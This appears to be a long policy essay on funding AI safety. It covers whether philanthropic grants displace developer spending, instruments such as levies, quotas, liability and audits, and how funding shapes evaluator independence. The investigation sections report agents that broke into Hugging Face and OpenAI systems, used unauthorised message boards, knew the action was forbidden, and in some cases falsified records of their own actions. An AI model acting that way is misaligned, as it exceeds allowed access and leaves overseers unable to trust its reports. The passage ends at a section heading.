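No study appears to have measured whether charitable grants for AI safety lead developers to spend less on it themselves. Researchers would need to know what developers spend on each kind of safety work, which developers rarely disclose, and estimate what they would have spent without the grants. The best-studied comparable case is foreign aid for health, which pays for services that governments might otherwise fund themselves.

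In *Public financing of health in developing countries*, Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) examined government budgets from 1995 to 2006. They estimated that for every dollar of health aid a government received, it spent between $0.43 and $1.14 less of its own money on health, which corresponds to a d of 0.43 to 1.14. Developing countries' own public spending on health nearly doubled in total over the same period, so displacement can occur while budgets grow. When aid went to non-governmental organisations instead, governments' own health spending rose.

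In May 2012, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid published a reanalysis that attributed the displacement to outliers and questionable data. They withdrew it within two months, explaining in *Retraction* (2012) that they had reported results from the wrong statistical model. The model they had meant to use, which controls for lasting differences between countries, gave results similar to those of Lu and colleagues.

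A different criticism has held up better. David Roodman, in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), accepts that the correlation may be real but doubts that it shows the effect of aid. Governments that spend little on health might attract more aid, so high aid and low spending would go together even if aid displaced no government spending. Lu and colleagues used a statistical method intended to rule this out. When Roodman applied a stricter version, its validity test began to fail.

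Later estimates vary. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (2013), Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, including members of the original team, estimated that each dollar of aid displaced $0.46 (95% confidence interval $0.24 to $0.67). The newest study, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), found much less displacement across 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. When health aid through governments rose by 1% relative to the economy, governments' own health spending fell by 0.026%, or roughly 16 cents per dollar for a country with average aid and average health spending. The effect disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured spending per person, and they found no displacement from aid that bypassed governments.

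Displacement may persist even if donors make their support temporary, as the OECD requires of aid to polluters. *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* (Dieleman and Hanlon, 2013) estimated that a $1 increase in aid led a government to spend $0.62 less of its own money, but that a $1 decrease had no statistically significant effect. Governments may therefore not return to their old spending when donors leave, although the second estimate is so imprecise that it is also compatible with governments replacing the whole dollar.

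Displacement also depends on what the aid buys. Gavi, an international alliance, buys vaccines for countries whose income is below a certain limit. *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2019) compared countries just above and just below the limit, which should otherwise be similar. Gavi supplied enough hepatitis B vaccine for about 75% of infants, but vaccination rates rose by less than ten percentage points. Most of the aid paid for vaccinations that would have happened anyway. An earlier version, *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (2015), found large effects and little displacement for some newer, more expensive vaccines, though these results were not consistently significant. Both findings apply mainly to countries near the income limit, not to the poorest.

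Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, similarly suggest that countries may differ because governments are more likely to cut their own spending when aid pays for something they already fund than when it extends an existing programme. They also point out that displaced health money can do good elsewhere, for example by paying for a plant that cleans drinking water. The money an AI developer saves may have no such benefit, and could increase the danger if it pays for more capable models.

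The estimates from the health studies don't carry over to AI safety, because a company in a commercial race has different incentives from a health ministry. The studies are more useful as evidence that displacement depends on whether the other payer would have paid for the same thing anyway, and perhaps on whether the money goes through that payer. A grant to an independent organisation for work that developers neglect should therefore displace less developer spending than a grant that helps a developer with work it already does.

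### Which safety work displaces least?

The table below applies that lesson to several kinds of safety work. The ratings are judgements, not estimates from data.

| Work | Likely displacement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making products more reliable | High | Customers will pay for it |
| Protecting a developer's own models from theft | High | The developer has a lot to lose |
| AI control | Medium and probably rising | Break-ins by AI agents are costly for developers |
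| Outside testing and investigation | Low to medium | Developers want some tests, but not those likely to embarrass them |
| Ambitious alignment research | Low | The commercial benefit is distant and rivals can copy the results |
| Policy advocacy | Low, possibly negative | Developers have little reason to campaign for rules that cost them money |
| Ways to verify a treaty | Very low | Governments would use most of the results |

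Whether charitable funding for outside testing replaces developers' own spending depends on the type of test. A developer that needs to reassure business customers may already be willing to pay for a standard security test, so a free one would replace much of that spending. The developer is less likely to pay an outsider to look for evidence that its new model deceives people and to publish the results. Funding an investigation after an accident could either replace developer spending or add to it, depending on whether the developer would otherwise have hired someone equally independent.

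The rating for AI control could change quickly. OpenAI's new monitoring suggests that the company will pay for some safeguards without help. A donor might still fund control methods for more capable future models, because developers have less immediate reason to prepare for them.

Successful policy advocacy could make displacement negative, since a law that requires more safety work would lead developers to spend more on it. Developers might also respond by spending more on lobbying. This wouldn't count as displacement, because lobbying isn't safety work, but it could cancel some of the advocacy's benefit. It probably wouldn't cancel all of it, since each further dollar of lobbying tends to achieve less than the one before, and the public may trust charities more than the companies.

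Low displacement does not make a grant good, because a worthless study that nobody else would fund displaces nothing. A donor should multiply the good that a dollar of the work does by 1 − d. Suppose reliability research does 5 units of good per dollar with a d of 0.8, control research does 6 with a d of 0.5, and treaty research does 2 with a d of 0.05. A donated dollar then achieves 1 unit in reliability, 3 in control and 1.9 in treaty research. Control research is the best choice even though half the gift replaces the developer's own spending. (This assumes that the freed money does neither good nor harm. If developers used it to race faster, control research would look worse.)

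Donors can also reduce displacement through the terms of a grant. Federspiel and Borghi mention co-financing requirements, under which a government must put its own money into a programme to receive aid. A charity that tests AI models could similarly refuse to start until the developer had agreed to pay half the cost. This would work for tests the developer wants, but the developer could decline any it would rather avoid.

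## How could developers be made to pay?

Only a binding promise or a law can make developers pay for safety work they would rather avoid. The options differ in what triggers the payment, who sets the amount, and whether developers pay anything before a catastrophe.

### Promises

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received close to that amount and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.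 Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could still deny breaking it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the compute in the final year. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected other teams to contribute, and the four years do not end until July 2027.

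Even on the most generous reading, the promise was smaller than it seemed, because the 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023. Suppose a company has 100 chips when it makes such a promise, and the number doubles every year. In the fourth year it has 800. Twenty chips are then 2.5% of its computing power, and five chips are 0.6%.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check the promise or penalise the company for breaking it. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to secure its compute, and he took no part in its work after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

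Developers could avoid losing ground to rivals by all making the same promise, but competition law may be an obstacle. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Those four companies, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord in September 2026, committing to internal controls, outside assessments and regular meetings on safety standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks the meetings provision might serve as permission to cooperate. But the commitments are voluntary, and none specifies how much a company must spend.

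### Spending quotas

A quota would set a legal minimum for safety spending instead of letting the company choose its own figure. In October 2023, a group of prominent researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use, Insurance Journal reported. Anthropic's 6% is a share of compute, not funding, but if the two were comparable, a one-third quota would require the company to raise its share more than fivefold.

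*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026), proposes that developers commit to using 25% of their compute for safety once AI reaches 205 points on ECI, an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is based on a rough comparison with nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. Developers might agree more easily to a quota with this kind of trigger, because they would be agreeing to it before it cost them anything.

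A quota would bring in money before any accident, but it would measure only what a company spends, so a developer that found a cheap and effective safety method would get no credit for it. It would also encourage companies to relabel other research as safety. Anthropic counted work that advances both safety and capability as capability work, but under a quota it would have a reason to count it as safety. If 6% of its research compute went to safety alone and another 20% served both purposes, it could report 26% without reallocating any compute.

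In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that auditors might catch this if companies logged every computing job with the chip-hours used, the user, the model and the data. Someone could then separate capability research from everything else. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported a 10% safety share might really have only 4%.

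### Taxes and levies

A tax collects money from developers without requiring them to do safety work themselves. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to compensate the people it harms, and to fund regulators. Companies already file tax returns, and governments already audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while opponents of most other bills can demand a larger one.

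A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $670 million a year, more than the 2025 total in the table of philanthropic funders.

Most current American proposals would spend the money on things other than AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly would have technology firms pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which Faivre and Cen believe is the first of its kind in the country.

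Electricity is easy to tax because utilities already measure it, although the part used for AI is hard to separate. But electricity use reflects a company's size better than the danger it creates. Of the three developers in the earlier example, the large and careful A would pay most and the small and reckless C least. C would pay more if it ran extra safety tests, since tests use electricity. A government could exempt safety work, but that would give companies another reason to relabel other work as safety.

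Ohio charges data centres more directly for risk. If a utility expands the grid for a data centre that then uses less power than expected, households may have to cover the cost. The state therefore makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The data centre pays for the risk its plans create, and households do not have to wait for a loss and then sue. Charging developers for catastrophic risk in this way would be much harder, because a model's danger, unlike a data centre's capacity, is not stated in a contract.

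### Sending the bill afterwards

In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) proposes charging developers after harm has happened, as Vermont does with large greenhouse-gas emitters. If AI led to a wave of cyberattacks, for example, the developers of the models involved would repay part of the public money spent on recovery. Companies that replaced workers with AI too quickly could also owe money for retraining. Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than expected because only a few companies make the most advanced models. But he admits it is a big assumption that the attacks could be traced to AI. Critics also object that Vermont's law punishes companies for conduct that was legal at the time, and an AI version could face similar challenges.

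A fund like this could help when harm is spread over so many people that hardly anyone would sue. But it pays to repair harm after the fact, so it would lead to more prevention only if developers spent money on safety now to avoid a bill later.

Liability relies on the same threat, but a court decides the amount. Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the threat is too weak under current American law. A victim generally has to prove negligence by showing that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding, but not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer had run the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a model it did not understand. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to advanced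 AI, as courts already do to blasting.

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) consider strict liability too punitive for AI and worry that it would hold back innovation. They propose guarantee schemes, at least partly funded by the industry, to compensate victims whose claims would be too costly or uncertain to pursue in court. Another option is to keep the fault requirement but make developers prove that they took enough care.

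Weil replies that liability would slow AI innovation only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when developers ought to slow down. Guarantee schemes could compensate victims more quickly than lawsuits, but these schemes would give developers little reason to be careful unless riskier companies had to contribute more.

### Damage that a company cannot pay for

Even strict liability stops working when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and insurance, and its models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance.

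| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Expected saving from the programme | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of the programme | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The programme is worth much more to society than it costs, but a developer that cared only about money would not spend $1 billion to save $50 million. The figures in the developer's column would be the same whether the catastrophe cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion, because bankruptcy limits how much the developer can lose.

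Insurance raises the limit, but not by enough. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says the largest policies today cover around $10 billion. This is roughly the cost of 1,000 deaths at the value American regulators put on a life. Compulsory insurance would still improve on lawsuits alone, because developers would pay premiums before any accident and insurers could charge careless developers more.

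Weil would also make developers pay in advance for uninsurable catastrophes, when their systems cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial, where some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay the victims ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages for the risk that the system might have done something far more destructive. The punitive damages would be largest where preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

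Suppose near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes in the example, so the developer has a near miss about every ten years. If each costs it $100 billion, it expects to pay $10 billion a year, which equals the expected harm. The safety programme is then worth buying, assuming it also halves the number of near misses. But if near misses were only ten times as common as catastrophes, each would have to cost $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay. Weil accepts this limit. If near misses are rare, he thinks governments may need to approve models before release, as they do drugs.

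American courts could not adopt his proposal without changes to the law. Weil told AXRP that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how large they can be compared with ordinary damages. That limit would be a serious obstacle in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where the actual damage was small. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and experts on each side would give them very different answers. Weil replies that juries only need to be roughly right on average, since developers respond to what they expect to pay. But if juries consistently dismissed the danger, developers would spend too little on safety, and if juries exaggerated it, useful products might never appear.

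### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay a larger share. A formula would estimate each company's risk from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. American regulators use a similar method to set what banks pay for deposit insurance.

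If the developer in the example had four rivals with $100 billion each, the total available would rise from $100 billion to $500 billion, which is still only 5% of the $10 trillion. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

The developer that causes the catastrophe still loses only its own $100 billion, so the rule does not directly give it a stronger reason to be careful. But its rivals now have up to $400 billion at stake in its behaviour. Friedman expects them to monitor one another and share safety methods. He compares this to the mutual insurers that many large American law firms have set up despite competing for clients. Developers might need protection from competition law to cooperate so closely. The formula would also have to account for each company's behaviour, not just its size.

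### Audits that developers must buy

A government could also require developers to hire outside auditors. The law would specify what the auditors must check, and the developer would pay their fee before release or on a fixed date, whether or not anything had gone wrong. This fits the OECD's rule for dangerous sites. Illinois's SB 315 takes this approach. The White House accord provides for outside assessments but does not require companies to get them.

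An audit costs little compared with a third of a research budget, and does not by itself make a model safer. But most of the other instruments depend on audits or something similar. A regulator cannot enforce a quota without checking a company's logs, and an insurer cannot set a sensible premium without an independent estimate of the risk. An auditor may be lenient towards a company that chooses and pays it, but the fee could come from a levy and someone else could choose the auditor.

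The table compares the instruments as they stood in late 2026.

| Instrument | What triggers payment | Who sets the amount | Does it pay for safety before a catastrophe? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The company's own promise | The company | Yes, if the company keeps it | Voluntary |
| Spending quota | Doing AI research | Legislature or regulator | Yes | Proposed |
| Tax or levy | Electricity use, revenue or another taxed activity | Legislature | Yes, if the government spends the money on safety | Approved in Virginia for data-centre electricity; federal plans only proposed |
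| AI superfund | Harm that costs the public money | State agency | Only through the threat of a bill | Proposed; Vermont has a climate version |
| Negligence liability | Harm caused by a lack of care | Court | Only through the threat of a lawsuit | Existing law |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risk | A near miss | Court | Yes, if near misses are common enough | Proposed |
| Shared residual liability | Damage that one company cannot cover | Formula | Only through rivals' fear of the bill | Proposed |
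| Outside audit | A release or a fixed date | Auditor's fee for checks the law requires | Yes, but only for the audit | Voluntary under the White House accord |

Measures that raise money early do little to distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. Liability does this better, but the money mostly arrives late, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Governments could reasonably combine a levy, which pays for research that benefits everyone, with liability and compulsory insurance, which reward each developer for its own care.

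### Do customers end up paying?

All these instruments charge the developer first, but the developer may recover the cost by raising prices, as the OECD intended. Weil also expects customers to pay part of the cost. This would be a problem if a tax meant for developers fell mainly on customers who have little to do with the danger, such as small businesses that cannot easily do without AI.

Gan similarly asks whether, if a regulator demands more safety research, the computing power should come from customers or from capability research. The answers again come from a scenario model with assumed risks and are not forecasts. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the developer's compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. Gan first moves compute from customers to safety, which leaves customers with about 35% and safety with about 15%. Gan then asks where the next unit should come from.

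Taking a unit of compute from capability research cuts the danger by 25% more than taking one from customers. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn before each more capable model arrives. People also live with the dangers of each model for longer, but in this scenario the extra learning matters more. The drawback is that customers wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research frees up when it finishes.

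Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much of that compute customers could use. If they could use more than 63.5% of the developer's total compute once the research was finished, delaying it would cause a large loss, so the next unit should come from customers. Otherwise it should come from capability research. The answer also changes if research takes up more of the compute to begin with. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss even if customers could use everything the research freed. The same is true if the regulator is willing to impose about three times as large a loss on customers.

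These results favour charging for the activity that creates the danger, at least for a company like Anthropic, but customers lose services in both cases. Gan's model contains no prices, so it cannot show how much of the cost would fall on shareholders. It also assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the split, which would be one of the hardest parts of any real quota.

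### Could developers move away?

A developer might move to a country that charges less. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water could send computing abroad. A tax on sales would be harder to escape, because a company that moved its data centres would still have the same customers.

A developer can also be held liable after moving abroad. Weil points out that a foreign company would still be liable for harming people in a country with strict laws, but that the victims might collect nothing if it kept few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. The threat to move is therefore a better reason for countries to coordinate their charges than for donors to pay.

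### Should donors fund enforcement or research?

Nobody seems to have compared what a donor achieves by helping to make developers pay with what they achieve by funding safety research. As a rough calculation, suppose a $10 million campaign could help bring about the 1% levy, which would raise $670 million a year from one company. If all the proceeds went to equally useful safety research, the campaign would only have to raise the chance of getting a single year of the levy by 1.5 percentage points to do as much good as funding research directly. If a tenth of the proceeds went to safety, it would have to raise the chance by 15 points, which is much harder, especially against an industry that can afford to lobby. A donor should therefore care as much about where a levy's proceeds would go as about whether it passes.

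Research grants would still be needed if these efforts succeeded. Weil expects developers to spend too little on safety research even if they have to pay for the harm they cause, because the research is a public good. He suggests that government prizes and subsidies, along with philanthropy, could fill the gap. Until a levy pays for this research, a donor who moved all their money into enforcement would leave the research underfunded.

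Some grants would both support safety research and help make developers pay. Courts and insurers need better ways to estimate how much harm a model could cause, and Weil wants technical researchers to prioritize this work. Regulators also need a way to tell safety research from capability research in a company's logs. Developers have little reason to pay for tools that would increase their bills, so donors who fund this work probably displace very little of the companies' spending.

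## Can developers pay for safety research without controlling it?

If developers pay for AI safety, as the polluter-pays principle requires, they may gain influence over the people who check whether their models are dangerous. A town downstream of a polluting mill would want the mill to pay for water tests, but few residents would trust a laboratory that the mill had hired and could fire. A charity could pay the laboratory instead, but then the mill would pay nothing. The town needs a way to make the mill pay without letting it control the tests.

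### How a funder can influence research

Suppose a developer pays a laboratory to find out whether its new model deceives people. Without asking anyone to falsify a result, it could influence the research in five ways:

- **Choice of questions.** It could ask whether the model lies to customers, but not whether it lies to the company's own safety monitors.
- **Access.** It could provide the finished model but no records of its training.
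- **Publication.** It could delete passages from the report or delay it until after the model's release.
- **Renewal.** It could hire a different laboratory next time.
- **Employment.** It could offer the researchers well-paid jobs, which they might not want to put at risk.

A research group that refuses a developer's money doesn't have to worry about losing a contract and can more easily choose its own questions. But even a group funded entirely by donations needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, and its staff may hope to work for the developer one day.

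### What sponsorship does to findings

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often (19% to 51%). If 50 out of 100 other studies reported favourable effectiveness results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

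Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A well-run trial can still mislead if it compares a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Similarly, an evaluator could correctly report that a model passed a test that was unlikely to reveal deception.

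Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

The gap can be far larger when a finding threatens a whole industry. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 (13%) of the other 75. Some authors with industry ties may have held their views before they took the money, but that would still mean the industry had chosen whom to support.

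### The tobacco industry's research councils

In January 1954, American cigarette companies promised to support research into smoking and health and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. It had a board of outside scientists and funded university researchers who were free to publish. Much of their work was sound. But many of the grants went to the general biology of cancer and other diseases, which let the companies keep saying more research was needed when the evidence against cigarettes was already strong. Company lawyers also picked "special projects" that might help in court. The Council closed under the industry's 1998 settlement with American states, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used it in a scheme to deceive the public.

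A second tobacco body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, shows how much it matters who selects the projects. Outside scientists reviewed most of its proposals, but tobacco executives on its board approved some themselves. In *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict of Interest* (1996), Barnes and Bero found that between 1989 and 1993 about $11 million went to projects the scientists had reviewed and about $4 million to projects the executives had approved. The same companies funded both groups, but the executives' projects were more likely to deal with second-hand smoke and to support the industry's position.

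The comparison with AI is limited because the tobacco companies wanted to hide a danger that their own scientists had recognised, whereas AI developers describe the danger in public and employ people to reduce it. But a developer could do something similar to the Council without meaning to deceive anyone. If it funded only research on making models more reliable, it would support good science while nobody studied whether it should release the models at all.

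### Technology money in universities

Technology companies already fund many of the academics who might criticise them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at 135 professors working on AI at four leading North American universities. They could trace the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58%) had received grants or fellowships from large technology companies. In a smaller group who worked on the ethics of AI, 32 of the 33 whose funding they could trace had received money from these companies, worked for them or had some other financial tie to them.

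These figures show how common the ties are, but not whether they change what anyone writes. Lundh and colleagues compared the conclusions of company-funded medical studies with those of independent ones, but nobody appears to have done the same for AI safety. The ties are also hard to avoid. An ethics board that excluded everyone who had ever worked for or taken money from a technology company might have almost no experts to choose from.

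### Evaluators' rules on company money

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has one of the stricter policies. It says it has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Its money comes from many foundations and individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office.

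The policy is expensive to keep. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that METR has to compete with developers for staff because judging their safety arguments takes people who understand the latest research. Raising money has recently become easier for METR. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report, puts the commitments METR raised in about six months of 2026 at around $71 million, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

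Other evaluators take developers' money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to assess its models and safeguards, citing the "importance and urgency" of the work, though it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture and Anthropic also announced a partnership in December 2025 that included a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture much more than its assessment fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

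Pooling contributions reduces each company's influence. If five developers pay into a fund and an outside panel awards the grants, none of them can easily punish a researcher alone. But an industry fund may not last. All five could stop contributing, and the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund appears to be winding down. The UK's Alignment Project puts a government institute in charge of the grants. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the fund's total in February 2026, so the programme could continue without OpenAI, though with less money.

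### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face break-in but paid no fee, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI let them use its models for the analysis free of charge, a benefit METR valued at about $400,000.

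METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they had reasoned, and whether they had tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

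OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It had reasons for them; for example, the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope, so the public got an independent account of only part of what had happened.

The Decoder has reported what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. The table compares this with what it received.

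| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
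| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI told METR that it had cut off its own researchers' access to the internal model too. But this meant no independent researcher could rerun the agents under slightly different conditions to see what else they would have done.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR warned in a draft that these probably contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them another batch of about 1,200, including some they had already seen. They learned only then that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. A report based on the first batch alone would have missed this, even though nobody had paid METR to overlook it.

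OpenAI could also delete any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had over a hundred. METR stated that, other than these quotations and any deletions the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The published report still included the embarrassing findings that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they often recognised this was not allowed.

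METR admits that the relationship influenced some of its judgement calls while drafting, editing and redacting the report, because it knew that a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It stands by its substantive conclusions. METR had no fee to lose, but it depended on being invited again, which gives a developer much the same power as deciding whether to renew a contract.

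### Letting evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The first results differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that the six researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports. It may ask them to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Some other evaluators have less freedom. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, for example, does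 narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Compared with the OpenAI investigation, these terms give Anthropic less control over access and publication without changing who pays METR. They are still voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement after a damaging report. But it would have to do so publicly, which could embarrass a company selling shares.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations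 with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. METR may set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny.

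Access also depends on whether employees feel safe talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but even if it is right, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say will probably say less.

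### Does philanthropy solve the problem?

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving defends charitable funding partly because the alternatives are poor. He argues that governments are slow and that companies should not regulate themselves, and he told Semafor that state AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff, according to The Next Web. The Hugging Face investigation supports his argument, since the charity-funded investigators could start the day they reached an agreement with OpenAI. A charity also has no product to protect, so researchers need not lose their grant over a finding that embarrasses a developer.

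But researchers who depend on a charity have to please it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, estimates that Coefficient Giving's main donors supply 30–40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. It also notes that one grantee, Redwood, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 but only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Nonprofits often record a multi-year grant all at once, so the fall may look worse than it was, but few organisations could plan comfortably around such figures.

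A dominant funder also affects which questions people study. After Coefficient Giving declined his request for $1 million, the founder of Coordinal Research complained of having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had an obvious reason to be unhappy, but Coefficient Giving itself admits to blind spots and wants other donors to join it. Even well-established groups rely on it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. An Epoch researcher who thought Coefficient Giving's whole approach was mistaken might hesitate to write about it.

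Donors can have ties to developers too. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that these ties had influenced any grants, and Berger says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Some donors also hold shares in the companies their grantees assess, which raises a separate question of whether the money they give is really the companies' money.

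A charity-funded evaluator can best protect itself by having many donors, as METR does, so that no single donor can force it to close by leaving. But this does not secure its access to developers' models, and donors who did not create the risk still pay for work that developers should fund.

### Separating payment from control

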